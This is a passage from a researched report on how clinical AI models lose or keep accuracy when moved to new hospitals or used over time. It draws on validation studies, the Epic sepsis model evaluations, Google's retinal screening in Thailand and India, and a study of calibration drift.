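A model's AUROC can change little even when its sensitivity or specificity gets much worse at the threshold a hospital uses. In one of the six studies, a model that detects neck fractures kept a sensitivity of about 85% on older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. At that specificity, it would raise 30 false alarms in every 100 patients without a fracture, instead of six. The study had only 50 patients without a fracture, so the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from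 about 56% to 81%. Suleman and colleagues' own figures don't show a general fall in specificity, although they describe it as the measure that suffers most when a model is moved. Three other studies reported specificity in both settings, and it rose in two and fell by one point in the third.

Developers can sometimes prevent part of the drop in performance. In another of the six studies, a model that finds multiple sclerosis lesions had an AUROC of 0.95 on internal data but only 0.836 on outside data. Adding artificial lesions to the training images raised the outside AUROC to 0.933.

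### Models that held up, and results that stay unpublished

*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes three that researchers tested on outside patients. Their scores went from 0.864 to 0.931, from 0.885 to 0.880, and from 0.849 to 0.861. The third model ranked the new patients about as well as the original ones, but its predicted risks were poorly calibrated for them.

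Some larger reviews also report little or no fall on average. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.86 on internal data and 0.84 on external data, a difference well within chance. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* gives a higher figure on external data (0.87) than on internal data (0.83). But pooled averages like these often compare different models. Only six of the 30 colitis studies tested models on both internal and external data. If developers test only their most promising models on another hospital's data, the external average can match the internal one even though every model tested there did worse than it had on internal data.

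A high average across studies is also weak evidence that a model will work at the next hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports an average sensitivity of 0.92 for models tested only internally and 0.90 for models tested on outside data. The 95% confidence interval for the second average runs from 0.77 to 0.96, but the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a further study would fall, runs from 0.32 to 0.99. The prediction interval is more relevant to a hospital thinking of buying such a model.

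Comparing the same model's scores on internal and external data is more informative. Pinto Neto and Pinho's (2026) review, *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, found ten such comparisons, and the external score was lower in eight. Only 20 of the 264 studies they assessed had an external test, although the median reported accuracy was 95.3%. Newer models do not clearly perform better on external data. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reports that internal AUROCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026, while external AUROCs tended to fall.

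All these figures come from tests that someone chose to run and publish. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* traced 127 new models and found an external test for only 32. If developers don't publish the results when a model fails at a second hospital, the published figures understate how much performance falls. Kelly and colleagues suspect a similar bias, because so many of the studies they reviewed reported high scores on both internal and external data.

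Selective publication can also make the falls look too large. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* points out that models with striking scores are easier to publish. Some of those scores are partly due to luck, which won't repeat at the next hospital. An independent team may also find it easier to publish a well-known model's failure than its success. Nobody knows how many tests remain unpublished, so the reviews can't show which bias is larger. Large falls do happen, but selective publication affects how common they appear to be.

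### AI and clinicians at home and elsewhere

A model whose score falls may still match or beat clinicians on the same patients. Chen, Li and Lin (2026) compared models with clinicians in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*. They searched a database of medical papers up to January 2024, using language-model classifiers followed by manual checks, and found 510 studies of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. They dropped 339 that gave too little information about patients or performance, which left 171 studies covering 209,772 patients. Researchers had selected these patients prospectively at hospitals and medical centres, so this evidence is somewhat closer to routine care than a test on archived data.

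| Accuracy in | AI | Clinicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | < 0.001 |
| The country or city where developers built the model | 82.9% | 77.3% | < 0.001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

On data from the hospitals where developers had built the models, AI was 5.6 points more accurate than the clinicians. On data from other hospitals it was 2.2 points less accurate, a difference that chance could easily produce. The clinicians' accuracy was almost the same in both groups, which suggests that the cases from other hospitals were not much harder for people. This is only weak evidence that the models were the problem, because the two groups contain different studies of different models, and the drop in AI accuracy from 82.9% to 74.1% did not occur in any single model.

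The definition of "elsewhere" is also loose. Chen and colleagues counted a test as local if it took place in "the same country or city" as development, and as non-local if it crossed a national or city border. A model built in Beijing and tested in Shanghai fits both descriptions. A test at a different hospital in the same city would count as local, even if that hospital used different scanners and kept records differently.

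Some studies must be missing from both groups, because the clinicians' overall accuracy (77.8%) is higher than their accuracy in either group (76.3% and 77.3%). The paper's text doesn't give the size of either group, so readers can't judge how many studies the 74.1% is based on.

The data don't establish the parity in Chen and colleagues' "performance parity paradox", in which models lose their lead over clinicians in underrepresented populations but remain about as good. In lower-middle-income countries, clinicians were 5.5 points ahead, almost exactly the size of AI's statistically significant lead in the settings where it was developed. The clinicians' lead wasn't significant because only about 5% of the studies came from those countries, so AI could be clearly worse than clinicians there, or better. No studies came from low-income countries.

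Matching local clinicians may also be a low standard. Chen and colleagues caution that heavy workloads, poor equipment and a shortage of specialists can make clinicians in poorer regions less accurate, and they want developers to meet an objective standard as well. A model that only matches local clinicians may still help where doctors are scarce.

The 171 studies span more than two decades and include few language models, so the exact percentages may not apply to current products. But the results are still a good reason for developers not to assume that a model that outperforms clinicians in one city will do so in another.

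### A worse model or harder patients

A model's score can fall at a second hospital even if it does as well on each kind of patient as it did at the first. Suppose a model errs on 5% of routine patients and 20% of complicated ones. At the hospital that built it, 10% of patients are complicated, so its overall error is 6.5%. The second hospital is a referral centre where half the patients are complicated. The table shows the model's overall error there if its error rate for each kind of patient stays the same, and if both rates rise by five percentage points.

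| | First hospital | Second hospital, same model quality | Second hospital, worse model quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on routine patients | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Error on complicated patients | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Share of complicated patients | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall error | 6.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Error reweighted to the first hospital's mix | 6.5% | 6.5% | 11.5% |

Reweighting the second hospital's patients to match the first hospital's mix separates the two causes. Each routine patient counts 1.8 times (90% divided by 50%) and each complicated patient counts 0.2 times (10% divided by 50%). If the model is equally good at the second hospital, the whole rise disappears. If it is worse there, five points remain that are not due to the mix of patients.

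Real patients don't come in two neat types. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to measure how closely each new patient resembles the patients in the development data. It has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on the development data. This is a neural network that compresses each patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them.
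2. Run it on each patient from the new hospital. If it rebuilds a record badly, that patient is unlike the ones it learned from.
3. Use these similarity scores to reweight the new patients, or to split them into a similar group and a dissimilar group.
4. Score the prediction model again and compare the result with its internal score.

For the split, a new patient counts as similar if the autoencoder rebuilds that patient's record with an error no larger than the 90th percentile of errors for development patients. The developers can share the trained autoencoder with other hospitals without sharing the original records.

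Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried this on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals. All had received a new heart valve through a catheter, a thin tube that doctors usually pass through an artery in the groin. The team built a simple statistical model on data from four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every hospital. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). A lower score is better.

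Scores on the ordinary external test differed from the internal score at Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5. After reweighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so most of the apparent failure there reflected a different mix of patients. The gap remained at Hospital 5, where the death rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four. Reweighting raised that rate only to 2.8%. Patients with similar recorded measurements were apparently less likely to die at Hospital 5 than elsewhere, which is a concept shift. Reweighting can't correct for this because it uses the inputs but not the outcomes.

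A hospital's response to harder patients should depend on where it plans to use the model. If only the four development hospitals will use it, a poor result at Hospital 4 caused by unusual patients is no reason to abandon it, though they should flag similar patients. If Hospital 4 wants to use the model, it will need predictions for those unusual patients, and knowing why the predictions are worse doesn't make them safer. At all five hospitals, the model did worse on patients unlike those in its development data. These patients made up a substantial share at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend adapting the model. Hospitals 2 and 3 had few enough of them that they could use the model and withhold its predictions for those patients.

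Dissimilar patients could have worse Brier scores partly because more of them died, since the score tends to be worse where more patients die. A model that gave everyone the average risk would score 0.026 at Hospital 5 and 0.037 at Hospital 4, where 3.9% died. The team also calculated AUROCs, which don't depend on the death rate in this way, and again found differences between the groups. But Hospital 4 had only about 78 deaths, so when the team divided its patients into ten equal groups by similarity, each group had about eight deaths on average.

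Another way to find the cause of a fall in performance is to adapt the model one step at a time and see which step helps. *GreenRFM* (2026) describes this for a general model that reads radiology scans. At a new hospital, an early adjustment gave an AUROC of about 0.714. Keeping the main network fixed and training a new final layer on the hospital's own labels gave 0.768. The researchers concluded that local disease rates, diagnostic thresholds and the meaning of the labels mattered more than scanners. A different disease rate alone would not change an AUROC, so thresholds and labels are the likelier explanation. Retraining the whole model on local data, starting from the original, gave 0.821. Training only on that hospital's data gave 0.804, so the original training was still useful, though the model needed local data to benefit fully from it.

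### One external test or repeated local ones

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue for recurring local validation, in which every hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and keeps testing it afterward. They note that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will buy the model. Passing a test on such a dataset therefore supports a claim only about the population, place and period that the dataset covers.

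Their argument is strongest for models whose inputs depend on how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. Patients, treatment and record-keeping differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, that if a readmission model worked equally well in all three, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also cite Epic's sepsis model, which was criticized for its local performance. Epic then announced that it would tune the model to each hospital. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, agree with Collins and colleagues that performance will vary between places and over time.

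A model's performance can vary widely between outside datasets. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* describes a model that had an AUROC of 0.85 internally and 0.80 in its developers' external test, but 0.63 when another team tested it at hospitals in several countries. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested models that detect murmurs in heart recordings on two outside datasets and found very different results. On one dataset, two of the simpler models had AUROCs below 0.33, so they usually rated healthy patients as more likely to have a murmur than patients who had one.

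In *All models are local*, a longer version of the argument, Youssef and colleagues suggest that external validation may not even be necessary. Collins and colleagues partly agree. They call journals' demand for an external test with every new model "outdated and misinformed" because it encourages researchers to use small or unrepresentative samples. They accept that a model may not need an external test immediately if its development data are large and represent its intended patients.

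Models that many hospitals will buy still need external tests. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) describes a Stanford model for detecting collapsed lungs that was almost 10 percent less accurate at two other sites. A developer who learns this before release can fix the model once, instead of leaving each hospital to discover the problem. External tests help the developer decide whether to release a model, and each hospital can then run a local test to help decide whether to use it.

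Youssef and colleagues give two reasons against relying instead on a test from a similar hospital: nobody has a validated measure of similarity, and two hospitals with similar patients may have different equipment and routines. The autoencoder method is an attempt to provide such a measure. But Hospital 5 illustrates the second reason, because the model's results there still differed after the team had matched the patients.

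Local testing takes staff and computing time at every hospital. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and a co-author of the proposal, asked in Scientific American about the people and additional machines needed to check AI tools: "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?" In an article from Stanford HAI, he says hospitals should share procedures and software for training and evaluating local models, so that each one doesn't have to invent its own.

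*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software of this kind. Developers package a model once, and several hospitals can run the same package on their own archives without sending data elsewhere. The package includes ten benchmark scans, so that each hospital can check that its copy gives the same predictions as the original. To measure the model's accuracy on local patients, the hospital still needs its own labelled cases. Most of the platform's models are still at an early stage, and only two have completed prospective deployment.

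**Small samples.** A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who had the outcome and 100 who didn't. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, consider this too crude, because the number needed depends on the model and the setting. Many hospitals can't meet the rule. The five Dutch hospitals had the most patients of the 16 in their registry, but none recorded 100 deaths in eleven years of data. Hospital 5 had about 45. Meeting the rule doesn't guarantee a precise result. With 100 patients in each group, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, twice the median fall that Suleman and colleagues found.

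Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can be valuable. They point to a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, which researchers adapted to covid-19 using data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. A small test can also detect a large drop in performance. With 100 patients in each group, a fall from 0.85 to 0.63, as with the bleeding model, would show up clearly, but a fall of 0.03 would not. For common conditions that doctors can confirm quickly, a hospital may collect enough cases in weeks. For rare outcomes, the results of yearly tests would mostly reflect chance.

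*Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports that rural hospitals often lack the staff, equipment and data to validate AI, and suggests partnerships with academic centres. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of surveyed US hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced health systems ran such checks more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. Requiring every hospital to run its own tests could therefore deny useful models to the patients with the fewest alternatives.

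Larger institutions could do some of the work. Health Education England's *Local validation* suggests that experienced centres share their knowledge and take staff from smaller organisations on secondment. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) reported that in the United States, the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, planned a network of "assurance labs" to test models and follow their performance. Testing a model on a lab's own data would still be external validation, so to address Youssef and colleagues' criticism, the lab would have to use records from the hospital that wants the model. Several small hospitals could also pool their cases to have enough for a useful test, but a failure at one of them might not show in the pooled score.

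## What happened to models in routine use

A test on another hospital's stored records leaves out the staff who act on a model's output, delays in entering data, and changes over time. To study these, researchers follow models that hospitals already use. Most of these studies are observational. They don't randomly assign which patients or hospitals get the model, so a result usually has more than one possible explanation.

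### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic record software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

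Researchers at the University of Michigan then scored it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

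The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was correct.

Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital does before switching the model on. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

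Epic also pointed to 183 patients flagged by the model who had not received antibiotics in time. It said the model would probably have identified these patients when doctors might otherwise have missed them. The researchers cited the same 183 as evidence that the model added little, because they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. Both descriptions are accurate, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and what else the staff would be doing.

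### When an alert counts as early

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis and its starting time were defined, as Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

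Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00 with a fever. At 11:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score jumps at 11:15. At noon the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that uses noon as the onset time would count the jump as 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

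A later Michigan study tested how much this matters by scoring the same model on the same patients with three different cut-offs. It covered about 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results:

| Predictions included | Chance of ranking a sepsis patient above another patient |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
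| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The first figure is higher than any Epic had reported, and the last is barely better than chance. The hospital, patients and model were the same in all three rows, so a distribution shift can't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that some inputs reflected the doctors' existing suspicions. Similarly, a chest drain appears in an X-ray of a collapsed lung only after someone has made the diagnosis.

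Part of the drop is probably because sepsis is harder to predict earlier, when patients are less ill, which would make any model less accurate. But the second version of Epic's model, which the company redesigned partly to deal with this problem, loses much less accuracy when researchers count only predictions made before doctors act.

### Other hospitals and the second version

The first version also did poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the sites were hospitals in one study, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several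 illnesses. Sepsis rates were about 12% at the two hospitals with the lowest scores, and 4.0% and 4.8% at the two with the highest. The model probably did worse in such hospitals because very ill patients without sepsis look much like patients who have it, since a higher sepsis rate doesn't lower an AUROC by itself.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the model's first version on 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. Of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, 550 (10%) had an alert in the six hours before onset. The published sensitivity is higher, at 14.7%, because it leaves out sepsis patients whose alert came at some other time. In half of the cases with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after onset. Staff could see these alerts and may have ordered tests because of them, so the study doesn't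 show what would have happened without the model.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Three evaluations appeared in 2026:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model and were using its alerts.
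- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham in the Boston area, which had trained the model on its own patients but hid the scores from clinicians.
- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, also near Boston, which ran the untuned version and hid its scores too.

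| | AUROC per stay | AUROC when scored another way |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85, for sepsis in the 12 hours after each prediction |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.85 or 0.94, under two other definitions of sepsis |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.62, for sepsis in the 8 hours after each prediction |

The second version is clearly better than the first. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, and the first had AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only predictions made before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the second version's range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. The comparison may slightly favour the second version because its alerts were live while the first ran in the background. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. But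 the sepsis rate didn't rise after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

The model also has some weaknesses that high scores per stay don't reflect. It can't give reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. At a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases, the model would catch about 42% of the total. The score needed to catch 60% also varied from 14 to 37 between health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

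The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. At Mass General Brigham, two-thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, most of whom are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Dutta and colleagues found that it also fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, although counting only those made before cultures or antibiotics made no difference. The model's warnings may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

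The gap between 0.86 and 0.62 at Tufts comes from the unit of analysis. A score per stay compares the highest prediction in the eight hours before sepsis with the highest prediction in the whole stay of a patient without it. But staff see alerts one at a time, and scoring them that way gave 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when scored by stay. The 0.62 isn't directly comparable with the 0.75–0.85 at the four health systems, because Tufts used the untuned model and Tuttle and colleagues averaged the results across the hours of the stay, starting two hours after admission. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, so the later hours, which are harder to predict, strongly affect that average.

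Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a while after the first one, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Tuttle's team thinks early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts for the same patients. A hospital that wants fewer alerts should therefore test the silencing rule along with the model.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

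The Epic model's main weakness was its predictions. Google's retinal screening system in Thailand made accurate predictions but had problems with almost every other aspect of its use.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared the system with human graders on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The system found 97% of the cases that needed referral, and the graders found 74%. Its specificity was slightly lower than theirs, at 96% compared with 98%. All the photographs were clear enough to grade.

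Clinics then began using the system on patients as they came in. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019 and published their findings in 2020. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so the photographs came out dim or blurred. Each photograph also had to be uploaded to a remote server, which held up the queue where the internet was slow.

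The system also changed the nurses' work. Under its rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist, often at a hospital some distance away, even when the nurse could see little wrong with the eye. Nurses had to retake pictures, explain the referral and deal with patients who could not easily take another day off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the extra journey.

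A hypothetical example shows how much these problems can matter, even though none of them is a grading error. Suppose 1,000 patients have disease that needs referral. The system rejects the photographs of 21% of them and detects the disease in 97% of the rest, and two in five patients with a rejected photograph never see the specialist.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Photograph rejected | 210 |
| Of these, never see a specialist | 84 |
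| Photograph graded | 790 |
| Of these, missed by the model | 24 |

The clinics would lose 84 patients because of rejected photographs and 24 because of the model's mistakes. Raising the model's sensitivity from 97% to 99% would prevent about 16 of these losses. Halving the number of rejected photographs, by improving the lighting or dilating patients' pupils, would prevent about 39. The two-in-five figure is invented, and a real clinic would have to measure the actual rate. Some patients the model correctly flags will also fail to attend.

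A later prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand, which Brant and colleagues summarise, gave better evidence of the model's accuracy. It reported 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease. Two rounds of testing on stored Thai photographs had given sensitivities of 95.0% and 90.1% for the same disease. The model therefore did about as well on live patients as on stored photographs, at least when it produced a grade.

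A hospital can tell these two kinds of failure apart only if it counts rejected inputs, delays and missed follow-up appointments separately from wrong answers. Kopanitsa lists image quality, queue delays and differences between sites among the things the Thai programme could monitor without waiting for a specialist's diagnosis.

### Four unchanged systems over two years

The sepsis and Thai studies provide little evidence about how a model's performance changes over time. Kopanitsa followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. All four had met performance criteria for acceptance that were fixed in advance. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during the study.

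System A predicted which ward patients would move to intensive care within 24 hours. System B predicted sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. System C helped doctors in specialist clinics make diagnoses from laboratory results and records. System D used measurements from CT and MRI scans to predict harm within 30 days. Together they produced about 1.8 million predictions.

| System | AUROC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
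|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A gate that required only an AUROC of at least 0.75 would have passed all four systems in every period. But the predicted risks had become much less reliable. On its own, a slope of 0.71 means that a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to a real risk of about 73%, and a predicted 5% to about 11%. System A's intercept also fell from 0.02 to −0.36, another sign that it was overestimating risk. Its alert threshold stayed the same, so an alert no longer corresponded to the same real risk as at launch.

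**Why calibration changed before AUROC in Systems A and B.** AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked by risk. If late laboratory results raise or lower most patients' scores by a similar amount, the sickest patients will still rank highest, but the predicted risks will be wrong. In the first six months, System A's AUROC changed no more than chance would explain, while its calibration slope clearly fell.

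Successful treatment could produce the same pattern by preventing some of the predicted events. System A prompted staff to act through a list of high-risk patients, and System B did so through an alert. Systems C and D had no such alerts, and their slopes fell less. However, the share of System A's predictions followed by a transfer to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. If treatment had prevented many transfers, that share should have fallen, unless the patients had also become sicker. Kopanitsa acknowledges this kind of feedback but didn't model it.

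System D lost the most AUROC, 0.07, but kept the best calibration slope. Its AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months, when the change in its slope could still have been due to chance. So calibration didn't give the earlier warning here, although Kopanitsa says it usually does. A plausible reason is the kind of input System D used. Its drop in calibration was most closely associated with changes in which inputs were available, and some of its missing data came from scans that the software had only partly measured. If a scan lacks a measurement that separates a high-risk patient from a low-risk one, the two may change places in the ranking.

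### Missing data and late data

Kopanitsa then looked for changes that accompanied the fall in calibration. The figures below show the average change in the calibration slope, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation increase in the factor on the left. Negative values mean that calibration got worse.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
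| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in the outcome rate | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing and late inputs affect a model directly. If a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 10:00 but enters it at 10:40, a model that runs at 10:15 has to predict without it, although nothing about the patient has changed. In Systems A and B, missing data increased most among recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished forms. Age and sex describe a patient only roughly, and a hospital's mix of ages can stay the same while its record-keeping changes a great deal.

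The result held up in several checks. Missing and late data were associated with worse calibration in all 12 versions of the analysis, while the link with demographics had the expected direction in only six. Leaving out any one of the four systems didn't change the ranking.

These associations don't establish cause. Missing data increased over the same two years in which calibration got worse, and two steady trends tend to correlate even if neither causes the other. The pooled analysis allowed for time, and Kopanitsa checked whether missing data rose before calibration fell, which makes coincidence less likely. Neither step rules out a third cause, such as a new records procedure that changed both the inputs and the way staff recorded outcomes. The weak result for demographics doesn't show that patient mix is unimportant in general, since the mix may hardly have changed at these sites.

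The study is also limited to one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so nobody else can check whether a particular product behaved the same way elsewhere. Kopanitsa left out systems whose developers often retrained them or changed their thresholds. That makes it easier to see what happens to an unchanged model, but the results don't apply to actively maintained models. Four systems are also far too few to estimate how often deployed models get worse.

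### A retinal system that kept its accuracy

The follow-up of Google's retinal system in India covered a longer period than Kopanitsa's study and found no comparable loss. Brant and colleagues checked photographs taken between January 2019 and July 2023 at 45 sites in Tamil Nadu, ranging from rural vision centres to large eye hospitals.

About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 photographs at random from those the system had processed for all its partners. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 in the United States graded each one. The published results cover the 4,537 photographs that came from the largest partner, Aravind Eye Hospitals, and on which the three graders reached agreement.

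Random sampling can reveal disease in patients the model cleared, but most of the patients sampled are healthy. Only 146 of the 4,537 photographs showed severe or worse retinopathy, so the 97.0% sensitivity has a wide confidence interval, from 92.6% to 99.2%.

The system graded four of the severe cases as moderate but still recommended a referral for all four, because clinics refer anyone with moderate disease. Brant and colleagues therefore report that no severe case went without a referral. With 146 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. For the broader group of sight-threatening disease, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina, 3.7% of patients had no referral.

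The results probably overstate somewhat how well the system performs across all patients. The study leaves out photographs that the three graders couldn't agree on, which are probably the hard ones. The accuracy figures also exclude photographs too poor to grade. The system put 20.9% of photographs in that category, while the ophthalmologists put only 13.1% there. Its designers had set a strict standard so that the grades it did give would be more accurate. Rejections were more than twice as common in people over 60 (32.5%) as in younger patients (14.9%).

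The article combines all the quarters into one result, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell during the four and a half years. The combined figures are close to those from earlier tests of the same system, which makes a large, lasting decline unlikely. Several of the researchers worked for Google. The study also didn't track whether patients kept their appointments. The study is still strong evidence that a medical model can work well for years in busy clinics, including rural ones.

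### What the successes share

The rejection rate in India was 20.9%, almost the same as the 21% in the Thai clinics, but if every photograph of an Indian patient was unusable, staff dilated the pupils with eye drops and tried again. At the vision centres, an ophthalmologist reviewed cases over a video or data link, and at the large hospitals one examined every patient in person. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the photograph and the system alone. A rejected photograph was therefore less likely than in Thailand to leave a patient with no assessment and a long journey, though neither study measured how many patients eventually received care.

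Suitable training data probably helped too. Google's developers had used photographs from three Indian hospital datasets along with more than 130,000 from a larger collection, and the clinics in the follow-up used only three camera models. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a model whose training photographs were less like those it was tested on. The model was built on hospital photographs of dilated eyes and tested on pictures that field workers took with handheld cameras, without dilation, in house-to-house visits across India. When it sorted 20,489 eyes into referable, non-referable and ungradable, it put only 63% of the eyes with referable disease in the right group. About 30% of the eyes it called referable actually had referable disease.

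Not every model screens retinas well. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, systems tested in the same country for the same disease had sensitivities from about 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%.

The other evidence doesn't support the idea that models that read images keep their performance longer than models that read hospital records, even though a photograph depends less on what doctors suspect. Kopanitsa's System D used scans and lost more AUROC than the other three. The Epic Deterioration Index, a record-based model that predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, has held up fairly well. Its average AUROC was 0.79 across the 15 groups of patients that Patel and colleagues pooled, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so a hospital could still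 get much worse results than the average.

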